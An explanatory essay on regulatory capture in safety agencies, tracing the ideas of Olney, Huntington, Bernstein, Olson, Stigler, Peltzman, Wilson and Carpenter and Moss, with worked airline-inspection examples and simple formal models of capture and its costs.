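# Regulatory capture in safety regulation: how agencies come to serve the industries they oversee

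## What safety regulators do and why they are suspected of serving industry

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public agency comes to favour the industry it regulates over the people it exists to protect. Writers have applied the idea to almost every field of regulation, including railway rates, broadcasting and banking. In safety regulation, if an agency is too lenient with an airline, a drug maker or a reactor operator, people outside the firm may fall ill or die.

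A safety agency is a government body that works to reduce deaths, injuries and illness from a particular activity. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and airlines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees nuclear plants, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines and much of the food supply. An essay in American Heritage distinguishes between agencies that protect the public from injury and agencies with economic duties, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had authority over railroads, trucks and barges, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. The early charges of capture mostly concerned the economic regulators and apply only partly to safety agencies.

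Legislatures create safety agencies because they cannot settle technical questions themselves. Landis (1960), in a report on the regulatory agencies for President-elect John F. Kennedy, named atomic energy and jet aircraft among the developments that called for closer government surveillance. Members of Congress cannot work out how long an aircraft engine may run between overhauls, so they pass a statute with a broad aim and leave the detail to specialists. According to vLex's *Regulatory Agencies*, a legal reference entry, an agency normally combines rulemaking, deciding disputes and ordinary administrative work, functions that otherwise belong to separate branches of government.

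### The agency's tasks and resources

A safety agency has four tasks. It writes rules that turn the statute's aim into requirements a firm can meet or fail, such as how strong a seat must be or how much of a pollutant a chimney may emit. It issues licences, which firms need before they sell a drug, put a new type of aircraft into service or start up a reactor. It inspects plants, maintenance records and test results. It punishes violations with warnings, fines, licence suspensions or court cases.

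*Regulatory Policy-Making* (Sabatier, 1977) describes where officials have room for judgement. A rule can require no more than the industry already accepts, or what most informed people think feasible, or technology that does not exist yet, as the car-exhaust limits in the 1970 Clean Air Amendments did. An agency can approve applications as they arrive or attach conditions to them. It can grant exemptions freely or make the applicant prove hardship, and it can keep talking to a firm that breaks the rules or take it to court. Sabatier placed the results on a scale from "de facto self-regulation", where the agency makes hardly any effort to change what firms do, to "aggressive" policies that aim to end the harm. An agency can therefore move a long way towards an industry's preferences without repealing any rules, and outsiders would have trouble seeing much of the change.

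The agency needs legal powers, money, staff and information to do this work, and it depends on others for all of them. Its powers come from a statute, which Congress can widen, narrow or repeal. Most of its money usually comes from annual appropriations by Congress, though some agencies also charge fees to the firms whose applications they review. The president typically nominates its leaders and the Senate confirms them. Career civil servants work under these leaders, and many are engineers, doctors or scientists whom the industry would also like to hire.

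Safety regulators rely largely on information from the firms they oversee. A manufacturer tests its own product, keeps the records and knows the design better than an inspector could from a visit. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Massel counted the regulated industry among the participants in policymaking, partly because it supplies facts and arguments to Congress, the agency and the courts.

### How an agency makes a rule

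Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has set the basic steps by which US federal agencies make rules. Under the usual procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and explains its legal authority. Anyone may then send written comments, and firms, trade associations, unions, scientists and private citizens all do. The staff read the comments and decide what to change. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, where it answers the significant objections.

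Court review comes last. A firm that thinks the rule is too strict can sue, and in many cases a group that thinks it is too weak can sue as well. Judges can strike the rule down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which in practice means it failed to give reasons that fit the evidence. Staff therefore write a rule with judges in mind as well as the industry, since a court can strike it down years later because they left a detailed technical comment unanswered.

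Much of an agency's business does not go through this procedure. Massel observed that many agencies, perhaps most, worked mainly through negotiation and administrative decisions. According to him, most enforcement of the federal food and drug law rested on technical discussions between the agency's experts and the companies' experts. He thought this sensible because the work would bog down without informal settlements, and formal proceedings would needlessly damage companies that had slipped into trivial violations. Regular contact with the industry is thus part of the job and is no evidence of favouritism, but many decisions are shaped in discussions where the public has no representative.

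### The official with no stake

Suppose an airline asks the FAA for permission to inspect an aircraft part half as often. If the FAA agrees, the airline saves on mechanics' time and can fly its aircraft more. The official who signs the approval gets none of that money. If the part later fails in flight, the passengers and crew suffer, the airline faces lawsuits and loses customers, and the official draws the same salary. Why would the official side with the airline?

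Safety officials seem, if anything, to have more reason to refuse approval than to grant it. The official who signed an approval can be identified after a crash, whereas few people will ever hear about an unnecessary inspection. Bribery could explain a lenient decision, but critics suspect agencies of serving industry even where nobody alleges a bribe.

A safety official and an airline may agree because they want the same thing. Bernstein argued in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that where regulation exists mainly to protect health and safety, the agency's idea of the public interest tends to be close to the firm's business interest. He pointed out that no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or market an unsafe vaccine. If he is right, an observer can learn very little from agreement between a safety agency and its industry, since a sound decision and a captured one can look alike.

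A firm's interest in safety only partly overlaps with the public's. It saves money at once by reducing a safety margin, while the accident may never happen, and if it does, passengers or neighbours bear much of the loss. The hard cases in safety regulation arise from this difference, such as disputes over whether one more test of an aircraft is worth its cost.

An official who gains nothing from the airline's saving also loses no money when the part fails, and so has no financial reason to resist other pressures. The question is then what those pressures are, and the first writers to address it looked for the answer in the agency's need for political allies.

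### The suspicion before 1971

Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, supposes that capture must be as old as regulation, and notes that Woodrow Wilson remarked on it in 1911. The most famous early statement is older and concerns the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and commercial shippers had complained for years of exorbitant and discriminatory railroad rates. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was about to become US attorney general, wrote to advise the railroad president Charles E. Perkins against seeking repeal of the law that created the Commission.

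Olney argued that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads, even though the courts had limited its powers and the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected that the older such a body grew, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". It would then stand between the railroads and the people and protect the companies from hasty and hostile legislation. He therefore thought it wise "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

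Scholars and politicians have since quoted the letter as proof that the first national regulatory agency was captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter does not prove this. It records a prediction made in 1892 by one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, and contains no direct evidence of how the Commission later behaved.

The Commission's conduct in the following years fits the prediction badly. A history from the Cato Institute (2015) describes how the Commission, under its new chairman William Morrison, began to challenge railway rates systematically and pressed the companies to keep them "just and reasonable". The railroads challenged the Commission in court and often won. In 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which gave the Commission the power to set maximum rates.

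That chronology comes largely from Huntington (1952), who nevertheless thought Olney far-sighted. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, he set out to explain why the Commission was losing its standing ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away). He started from the premise that every agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its legal powers, win its appropriations and fend off attempts to abolish it. Until the First World War, farmers, shippers and the White House supported the Commission, and the railroads opposed it. Shippers then lost interest because the worst rate abuses had ended, the farm vote weakened as cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s had little desire for restrictive regulation. The railroads, meanwhile, had decided to accept the Commission, and it turned to them for support because they were the group still paying attention.

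Huntington's evidence was uneven. He collected many pages of railroad praise for the Commission, but an industry may praise a regulator for being fair. He also described how, in 1950, the president sent Congress nearly identical plans to reorganise the Commission and several other agencies. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the Commission's plan by 66 votes to 13 but let the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission stand. Huntington concluded that railroad support had saved the Commission. But on the same day the Senate also narrowly rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, and his only explanation was a wry remark about senators wishing to be consistent for an afternoon.

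The trucking episode is better evidence because the Commission itself took a position. In 1932 it acknowledged that there was almost no demand for regulation to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted the government to set minimum charges so that their new competitors could not undercut them. The Commission endorsed trucking regulation that year and supported it until Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. The main farm organisations and most of the industrial shipper groups, whose predecessors had brought the Commission into being, opposed the measure.

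In Huntington's account, an agency can come to serve the railroads even if no commissioner owns railroad shares, because the agency has to defend its budget and its existence, and the firms it regulates can help. By the same logic, an agency can become stricter when it has support for doing so. Sabatier criticised a well-known attack on the timidity of federal air-pollution policy before 1970 because its author never acknowledged that virtually no organised constituency had wanted a bolder policy. He noted that officials and a sympathetic senator were willing to adopt an aggressive policy once they had worked to build such a constituency.

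In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the Princeton political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed that regulatory commissions pass through a life cycle of four phases. In gestation, organised groups press for a law and win one, usually with a vague mandate. In youth, the new commission has a crusading spirit and the public's attention. In maturity, it settles into routines, the public has moved on, and the commission struggles to keep its appropriations without the industry's help. In old age, it has a backlog of cases and too few staff, and it defends the status quo until a serious new problem prompts Congress to pass another law, which restarts the cycle.

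The life-cycle image is memorable but somewhat misleading. Posner complains that it suggests commissions decline from within, as bodies do, whereas Bernstein actually describes regulated firms conquering them. Historians also have doubts. William Novak, whose argument is summarised in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, denies that the founders of the American commissions were naive about corporate power. He argues that the conflict between public and private interests was central to their designs from the start. Weingast (1978) compared rival theories with the budgets that Congress had given to several agencies. His results, which he called tentative, were evidence against the life cycle and suggested that groups other than the producers had influence.

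Bernstein himself came to think the evidence was thin. In 1961, six years after his book, he complained that scholars had hardly studied how regulatory agencies make policy, and that writers on regulation were more willing to say what should happen than to find out what did. His life cycle also took for granted that the public loses interest in an agency while the industry does not, and everything else in it depends on that difference. The economist George Stigler offered a reason for the difference in a 1971 article. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* ranks that article among the most influential ever written on regulation.

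## Why a few firms with much at stake outweigh a large public

Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who had explained six years earlier why people with a common interest often do nothing about it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group will not necessarily pursue a goal that would benefit all its members, even if every member is rational and agrees that the goal is worth having. Political scientists had generally assumed that it would.

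Suppose a regulator proposes that airlines inspect a certain part twice as often. The rule would cost each of five airlines $100 million a year, and the extra safety would be worth $5 a year to each of 200 million travellers. The travellers would gain $1 billion in total and the airlines would lose $500 million, so the net gain is $500 million a year. (The example assumes that the airlines cannot raise fares to cover the cost. If they recovered all of it, each traveller would pay $2.50 more and have even less reason to care.)

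The airlines have a concentrated interest because there are few of them and each has enough at stake to make political action worthwhile. The travellers have a diffuse interest, since their stake is spread over so many people that no single traveller has enough reason to act. Olson's theory explains why the airlines may defeat the rule even though the travellers' total stake is twice as large.

### Free riders and small groups

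If the regulator adopts the rule, every traveller flies on safer aircraft, including those who did nothing to support it. Olson called this a collective good, a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of the group. A traveller therefore gains from supporting the rule only to the extent that her support makes adoption more likely. If an hour of her time is worth $20, spending an hour on a comment to the regulator costs her four times the $5 that the rule is worth to her each year. Even if she counts ten years of benefits, or $50, her comment would have to raise the chance of adoption by 40 percentage points to justify the hour. She does better to leave the work to others and benefit if they succeed, which economists call free riding, but the other travellers have the same incentive.

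A member of the public might still contribute to a campaign, reasoning that it will fail if everyone holds back. Olson replied that in a large group nobody notices one person's absence, so her decision does not affect what the others do. He also doubted that loyalty or conviction would draw enough contributions. No major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism and provide law and order.

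A small group is in a different position. Let V be the value of a collective good to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. The member gains F × V, so it pays her to provide the good alone if

F > C / V.

Defeating the rule is worth $500 million a year to the five airlines together, or $100 million to each. A single airline would therefore gain by paying for a campaign that was certain to succeed, even if the other four contributed nothing, as long as it cost less than $100 million. A successful campaign is worth $1 billion to travellers together, but each traveller's share is one in 200 million, so she would pay for it alone only if it cost less than $5. If success is uncertain, both limits fall in proportion, and each percentage point added to the chance of winning is worth $1 million a year to each airline and five cents to each traveller.

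Airlines also free ride, because each one receives only a fifth of what its lobbying wins for the industry and so spends less than would be best for the industry as a whole. If the firms differ in size, the largest tends to pay more than its share of the cost, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He cited the political scientist V. O. Key, who had found that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the cost.

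Olson's figures on who organises fit his argument. In a congressional index of lobbying groups from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These counts show who has a lobby, but not who wins. Olson thought that business as a whole was no stronger than organised labour or the doctors, because it too is a large group with a free-rider problem. Under his theory, firms have the advantage on narrow questions that matter greatly to one industry, such as a rule on inspecting aircraft parts.

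Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argued that they do so by compelling people to join or by selling them something that outsiders cannot have. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits. The Farm Bureau, the largest American farm organisation, gave its members first call on government advisers who taught better farming methods. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though it was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Olson attributed the fall to an agreement that limited the advisers' work for the Bureau and so made it easier for non-members to get their help. Low farm incomes in those years may also have made the dues harder to pay, so the episode supports Olson's explanation but does not prove it.

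### Why travellers stay uninformed

A traveller cannot even decide to free ride unless she knows about the rule. Learning about it would mean reading a technical proposal and judging whether the inspections are worth their cost, and what she learned would almost never change the outcome. She may therefore sensibly choose not to learn about it. Economists call this rational ignorance and credit the idea to Anthony Downs.

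Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* explains why voting does not solve the problem. Someone choosing between a train and a plane lives with her own choice, so she has reason to compare them. A voter chooses a representative every few years, and that one vote covers hundreds of policies, most of which hardly affect her. Stigler argued that no candidate could hold office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil import quotas, farm subsidies and airport subsidies, because few people choose a candidate over such issues. But if a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone who will grant them.

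### Stigler and the Civil Aeronautics Board

From these premises Stigler concluded that, "as a rule", industries acquire regulation and it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. He treated this as a purchase in which the industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fund-raising, in return for the use of the state's power to coerce. The industry may seek a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, or official control of prices.

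Stigler expected an industry to prefer limits on competitors over cash payments, because new firms would enter to share the cash. He estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. A payment of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry, except that refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not allow a single new trunk line, as the major long-distance carriers were called, between its creation in 1938 and his article in 1971. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, found considerable evidence that the Board protected existing airlines from new ones and let them charge fares as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they otherwise could have. Susan Dudley notes in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*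 that flights within a single state, which the Board did not regulate, were much cheaper per passenger mile than flights between states.

The airlines did not grow rich on this protection, however. The economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Board in the late 1970s, recalls in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years the Board refused to hear any application for a change of routes. Yet in the first half of the 1970s the trunk carriers earned an average of only 3 per cent on equity, the money their shareholders had invested. Economists usually explain that the airlines could not compete on fares, so they spent the extra revenue competing with more frequent flights and better service.

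Stigler also compared the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly on short journeys, and he found that the limits were looser where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served one railroad station to carry 14,000 pounds, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and thus competed with the railroad. These rules are hard to explain except as protection for the railroads. The correlation across all the states is weaker evidence. As Carrigan and Coglianese report, thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less risk from heavy trucks, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

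### Peltzman's correction

The Board did not let the airlines keep as much profit as a cartel could earn, as it should have if industries simply bought their regulators. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, explained such restraint by assuming that regulators seek as much political support as they can get, from consumers as well as producers. Raising prices to increase profits wins support from the industry but loses it among consumers.

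In his model, M is the regulator's political majority, p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Profit depends on the price and on production costs, c, through a function f(p, c). The regulator chooses the price that makes M as large as possible, which requires that

−(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂f/∂p) = ∂M/∂π.

The left-hand side is the support the regulator gains from a price cut that costs the industry one dollar. The right-hand side is the support it gains from one more dollar of industry profit. As long as the two differ, the regulator can gain support by changing the price.

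At the price that maximises the industry's profit, a tiny cut costs the firms almost nothing and still pleases consumers. A regulator who wants support will therefore make the cut, leaving the industry with less than the full profit of a cartel. The industry could get that full profit only if consumers did not react at all to the last increase in price. Consumers can have this effect without organising, as long as some of them would notice a higher price and blame somebody for it.

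Peltzman tested the idea on the Board's fares, using another economist's estimates for 29 routes. Each mile costs an airline less on a long flight than on a short one. A cartel would have raised its margins with distance up to about 600 miles, where cars and trains stop competing seriously with planes, and then kept them level. In 1968 margins rose with distance at the same rate below and above 600 miles, as they would if the Board was using profits on long flights to hold down fares on short ones. By 1974 this pattern had disappeared, because the Board had begun to base fares on costs. Peltzman admitted that his model did not help explain the change.

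### The same condition for a safety rule

Peltzman's regulator sets a price, but a safety agency sets standards. The version that follows is an adaptation and does not appear in his paper. Let s be the level of safety that the regulator requires and a the attention that the public pays to safety. Support, M(s, π, a), rises with safety and with profit. Profit, g(s), falls as the regulator pushes safety above the level that the airlines would choose for themselves. The regulator gets the most support where

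∂M/∂s = −(∂M/∂π) × (dg/ds).

The regulator thus tightens the standard until the support gained from a little more safety equals the support lost by reducing the airlines' profits. After an aircraft crash, public attention rises, and each addition to safety wins more support than before. If the airlines' profits matter as much to the regulator as they did before the crash, the regulator can now gain support by raising the standard, and does so. It lowers the standard again as attention fades. If travellers gave safety no attention at all, extra safety would win no support, and the regulator would require only what the airlines would have done anyway. The airlines would still provide some safety, because they lose money and customers when aircraft crash.

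This condition does not require the regulator to choose the standard with the greatest net benefit. The inspection rule is worth $1 billion to travellers and costs airlines $500 million, but the regulator will reject it if a dollar of airline profit brings more than twice as much support as a dollar of benefit to travellers.

The adaptation is too simple in one respect, because a regulator can lower a price more easily than it can repeal a safety rule. Repeal requires public notice and may end in court. The rule may well remain in force after the public has lost interest, while inspections become rarer and exemptions easier to get.

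### How safety laws pass

Stigler's best examples were policies that benefited a few firms at the expense of many customers. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson treated this as one of four cases, which differ in whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on few people or many.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
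| Many | Few | Client politics | Limits on new airlines |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car-safety standards |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, where employers face unions |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security pensions |

Most safety rules belong in the second row. The firms pay and the public benefits, which reverses Stigler's usual case, so the industry has reason to fight the rule rather than seek it. Congress passed many laws on pollution, worker safety and consumer products around the time of Stigler's article. In a retrospective quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman wrote that the industries "invariably resisted" this kind of regulation, and that the capture theory did not seem to account for it. But a costly safety rule can also protect large firms from small ones. Peltzman's example was the testing that the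 Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators.

Olson's logic alone implies that laws protecting a large public against the interests of a few firms should hardly ever pass. Wilson argued that they pass when someone he called a policy entrepreneur acts on the public's behalf, usually after a scandal or a disaster. One example is Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who published an attack on the safety of American cars in 1965. General Motors hired investigators to look into his private life, its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee, and Congress passed a car-safety law in 1966.

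Olson's theory can account for Nader fairly easily. A campaigner or an ambitious senator may gain a reputation, a career or the satisfaction of acting on a conviction, which gives that person a large stake in a cause worth $5 to each member of the public. News coverage also informs voters with almost no effort on their part. Stigler had allowed for this when he wrote that political decisions would reflect weak preferences better if information were easier to obtain.

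After the law passes, the airlines regain the advantage. The inspection rule still costs each of them $100 million a year, while news coverage fades and the senator takes up another cause. The remaining decisions concern deadlines, test methods and exemptions, and the airlines have the staff to follow them, while travellers don't. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Peltzman writes that the industry often, and perhaps mainly, resists the creation of a regulation but usually plays a prominent part in its later operation. He thinks Stigler's theory explains the operation much better than the creation.

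At this later stage, the industry usually wants to relax the rules. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that pressure to weaken regulation (corrosive capture) is now probably much more common than attempts to use it against competitors (entry-barrier capture). They also describe research that found mine safety enforcement varied with public attention and political leadership, as the adapted model predicts.

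### When diffuse interests win

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull thinks Olson's followers have misread the record. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he studied consumer policy, retailing, credit, medicines and agriculture in several countries and found that diffuse interests quite often won. In his view, their main difficulty is persuading legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, and organisation matters less. He says they succeed through "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, regulators and some firms unite around a broad public purpose such as protection from harm. This is how he explains why drug companies have had less power over American pharmaceutical policy than people commonly suppose.

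Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) relays the writer Jonathan Rauch's reasons why diffuse interests sometimes prevail. The public trusts weak groups more because they seem less selfish. Conviction moves people to act when money would not. Officials can take up a cause before anyone has organised behind it, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started a federal pension programme before retired people saw themselves as a political group. A diffuse interest can also ally with a concentrated one, as consumers do when they side with exporters against tariffs.

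Much of this is compatible with Olson's account of individual incentives. An official who acts for travellers spares them the work of organising, and so does an exporter who pays for a campaign that also helps consumers. Trumbull's cases do refute the prediction, which many observers drew from Olson, that a diffuse interest will always lose to a concentrated one. Case studies cannot show how often either side wins across regulation as a whole. A broader statistical study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), which Anat Admati cites in Lancieri and colleagues, found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on US policy, while average citizens and mass-based groups had little or none.

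David Bollier, writing in Resilience, adds that the internet has made it much easier for people to find one another and organise. Commenting certainly takes less time. A traveller who can send a prepared message in one minute gives up about 33 cents' worth of her time instead of $20 worth. But if the rule would bring her a benefit of $5, the message would still have to raise the rule's chances by nearly seven percentage points to be worth sending on self-interest alone, and somebody would first have to tell her that the rule existed.

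The later history of transport regulation also counts against Stigler. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told a White House committee on which Peltzman served to drop its plan for more competition between railroads and truckers, because most members of Congress had truckers and a branch of their union in their districts. The railroads and shippers stood to gain from the plan, and many had large sums at stake, but they were not lobbying for it. As president a few years later, Ford demanded a deregulation bill within 18 months. According to Peltzman, inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was tired of paying for the losses of bankrupt railroads. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's agenda. It also deregulated the airlines in 1978 and eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board.

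Industry lost these public contests over legislation, in which a politician could expect credit for siding with travellers or shippers. But few travellers will hear of a request to inspect one aircraft part half as often unless the part has already failed, so a politician has little to gain from opposing the request.

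## What counts as capture and what does not

If the FAA grants that request, the airline will inspect the part half as often and profit from the change, and no traveller will have objected. The agency could be captured, or it could be competent and have dropped needless inspections. Telling the two apart requires a definition of capture that excludes some decisions favourable to industry.

Carpenter and Moss offer a definition of capture that later writers have both used and disputed. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they had noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of claims that an agency was captured, few of them backed by solid evidence. Under their definition, regulation is captured when the law, or the way officials apply it, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry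 itself".

### The elements of the definition

Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that an opponent could show to be wrong. They do not choose how to measure the public interest. Some people would look to what democratic majorities and their representatives repeatedly decide, others to welfare economics, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. A defeasible account could be that airlines should inspect a part as long as the inspections prevent more harm than they cost, since an opponent could use accident records and maintenance bills to argue against a particular inspection. "The FAA should put people first" is too vague because almost any decision is compatible with it.

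Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests using statutes as the measure. By this measure, capture occurs when special interests push policy away from what Congress intended and towards the industry's aims. It is easier to judge a policy against a statute than against the welfare of 200 million travellers, but the industry may have helped to write the statute, and many statutes are vague.

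The shift must also be repeated, since a single lenient decision may be a mistake. An investigator might look at how the FAA handled its last fifty requests for fewer inspections and compare that with a baseline, such as the agency's earlier practice. Legislatures can make the shift too. State legislatures set most of the truck weight limits that Stigler studied.

Carpenter and Moss write "industry" for convenience, but accept that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulator. Any captor must have acted knowingly, though Carpenter and Moss leave some doubt about what it must know. An airline executive may sincerely believe that an inspection wastes money, and intend no harm to the public. If capture required intent to harm the public, hardly anyone could prove it. Elsewhere, Carpenter and Moss ask only whether the firms deliberately sought the outcome, which an investigator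 might establish from letters, meeting records and lobbying plans.

### Why a benefit to industry is not proof

From this definition Carpenter and Moss derive three standards of proof. Someone who claims capture should:

1. state a defeasible account of the public interest;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

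They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting all three in the United States, but even there they find the industry's own role hard to prove.

Stigler had recommended a much easier test. In a 1975 note, he advised researchers to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, so if an industry gained from a law, the law was probably meant to benefit it. The economist Roger Noll thought this method risked tautology. All regulation redistributes income, so every regulation has winners, and a researcher who looks for organised winners will almost certainly find some. The test therefore cannot distinguish captured agencies from honest ones.

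The federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills shows how easily one can mistakenly infer capture from an industry's acceptance of a rule. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and he presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit could have survived through inertia, because American rules are hard to change, or because the public supported it.

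Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, gave the objection a mathematical form. He modelled a drug regulator that faces firms with equal political influence and cares about its own reputation for safety. The regulator watches trials in which the harm observed up to time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise that averages zero, and σ is the size of that noise. The regulator wants to know μ but sees only X(t). Because an approval is hard to reverse, the regulator keeps waiting as long as the value of another month of data outweighs the political harm from delay.

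If a firm has submitted many drugs before, the regulator starts with less uncertainty about it and so can end its review sooner. In the model, this holds even for some firms whose safety record is worse than average. If organised patients are pressing for a treatment, the first drug for a disease also tends to get a quicker decision than later, better ones. Large firms submit more drugs and are often the first to submit one for a disease, so they tend to get quicker decisions even though nobody has favoured them.

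The model does not show that the Food and Drug Administration behaves this way, and Carpenter notes that real capture could add to the same advantages. But it makes some familiar evidence of capture ambiguous. A study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 found shorter reviews for firms with more employees and more applications, a pattern one would expect from either a captured agency or Carpenter's neutral one. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds other innocent explanations for why an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes, including that the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

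An industry's motive to influence a decision does not prove capture, and neither does the fact that it benefited. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. According to New Rambler Review, the historian David Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose their frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

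### Keeping rivals out and wearing rules down

Capture can make regulation stricter or weaker. In entry-barrier capture, an industry obtains or preserves rules that protect established firms from new competitors, and customers usually pay higher prices as a result. The Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit new trunk airlines is the usual example.

In corrosive capture, firms get regulation weakened, delayed or removed, so that it protects people less than the law intended or the public interest requires. They may seek to change a rule's text, its application or its enforcement. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss offer this as a plausible case of corrosive capture but do not claim to have proved it.

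One firm can want both kinds. A drug maker might support costly trials that hold back small rivals, and also press for lighter monitoring of the medicines it already sells.

### How much harm capture does

Whether a captured regulation is still worth having depends on the size of the loss. Moss and Carpenter express this with a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, either by reducing the benefits or by adding to the costs. A cutoff, η, is the net benefit that a policy must reach to be preferable to the alternative. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

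B − K ≥ η.

Capture is strong if it reverses that result, so that

B − K − C < η,

and weak if it does not. The dividing line is therefore C = B − K − η.

For example, a regulation with annual benefits of $10 billion and annual costs of $4 billion yields a net benefit of $6 billion a year without capture. If the alternative is no regulation, the cutoff is $0. If a new agency could deliver a net benefit of $4 billion a year, the cutoff is $4 billion.

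| Loss from capture (C) | Net benefit (B − K − C) | Cutoff of 0 | Cutoff of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Weak | Strong |
| 7 | −1 | Strong | Strong |

With a loss of 3 and a cutoff of 0, the public has lost half of what the regulation could have given it, but would lose the other 3 if the regulation were abolished. It therefore makes sense to reform the agency and recover as much of the loss as possible. With a loss of 7, the public would be better off without the regulation unless somebody can repair or replace it. The higher cutoff changes the verdict on the smaller loss, because a regulator worth 3 is better than nothing but worse than a new one worth 4.

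The choice of cutoff matters most for corrosive capture. If an industry got this regulation repealed outright, the public would lose 6 and be left with exactly zero. With a cutoff of 0, the formula still does not count this as strong capture, although the industry has won everything it wanted. Abolition is also an odd remedy for an agency that does too little. Carpenter and Moss therefore say that strong corrosive capture may call for an entirely new regime, and cite France, which replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

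The strength of capture in this sense differs from the extent of the industry's influence. If a regulation prevents enough deaths, an industry could shape most of its details and still leave the public far better off than with no regulation. A marginal regulation, with benefits of 5 and costs of 4, would become harmful if the industry's influence reduced its net benefit by more than 1.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Their evidence is case studies, mostly of American agencies, and their formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a regulation would have achieved without the industry's influence. The economist Mark Calabria argues that legislators should make the calculation earlier, when deciding whether to regulate. They should count the likely losses from capture among the costs, and leave the activity unregulated if the total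 exceeds the benefits.

### Bribery, lobbying and other explanations

Bribery, or paying for a decision, is not always capture, because one inspector can take a bribe without changing how the rest of the agency behaves. An industry can also capture an agency without committing a crime. Regular bribery could be a means of capture, but Moss and Carpenter think that outright purchases are unusual in the United States and that unspoken exchanges are more typical.

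Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it becomes capture only if it succeeds repeatedly and at the public's expense. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee looked for capture in Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005, and inferred it where industry was heavily involved and consistently influenced the results. Philip Wallach, the reviewer in New Rambler Review, objects that her data could not distinguish capture from businesses legitimately winning arguments. His objection is sound because, on his account, she never said what the public interest required, and so did not meet the first of the three standards.

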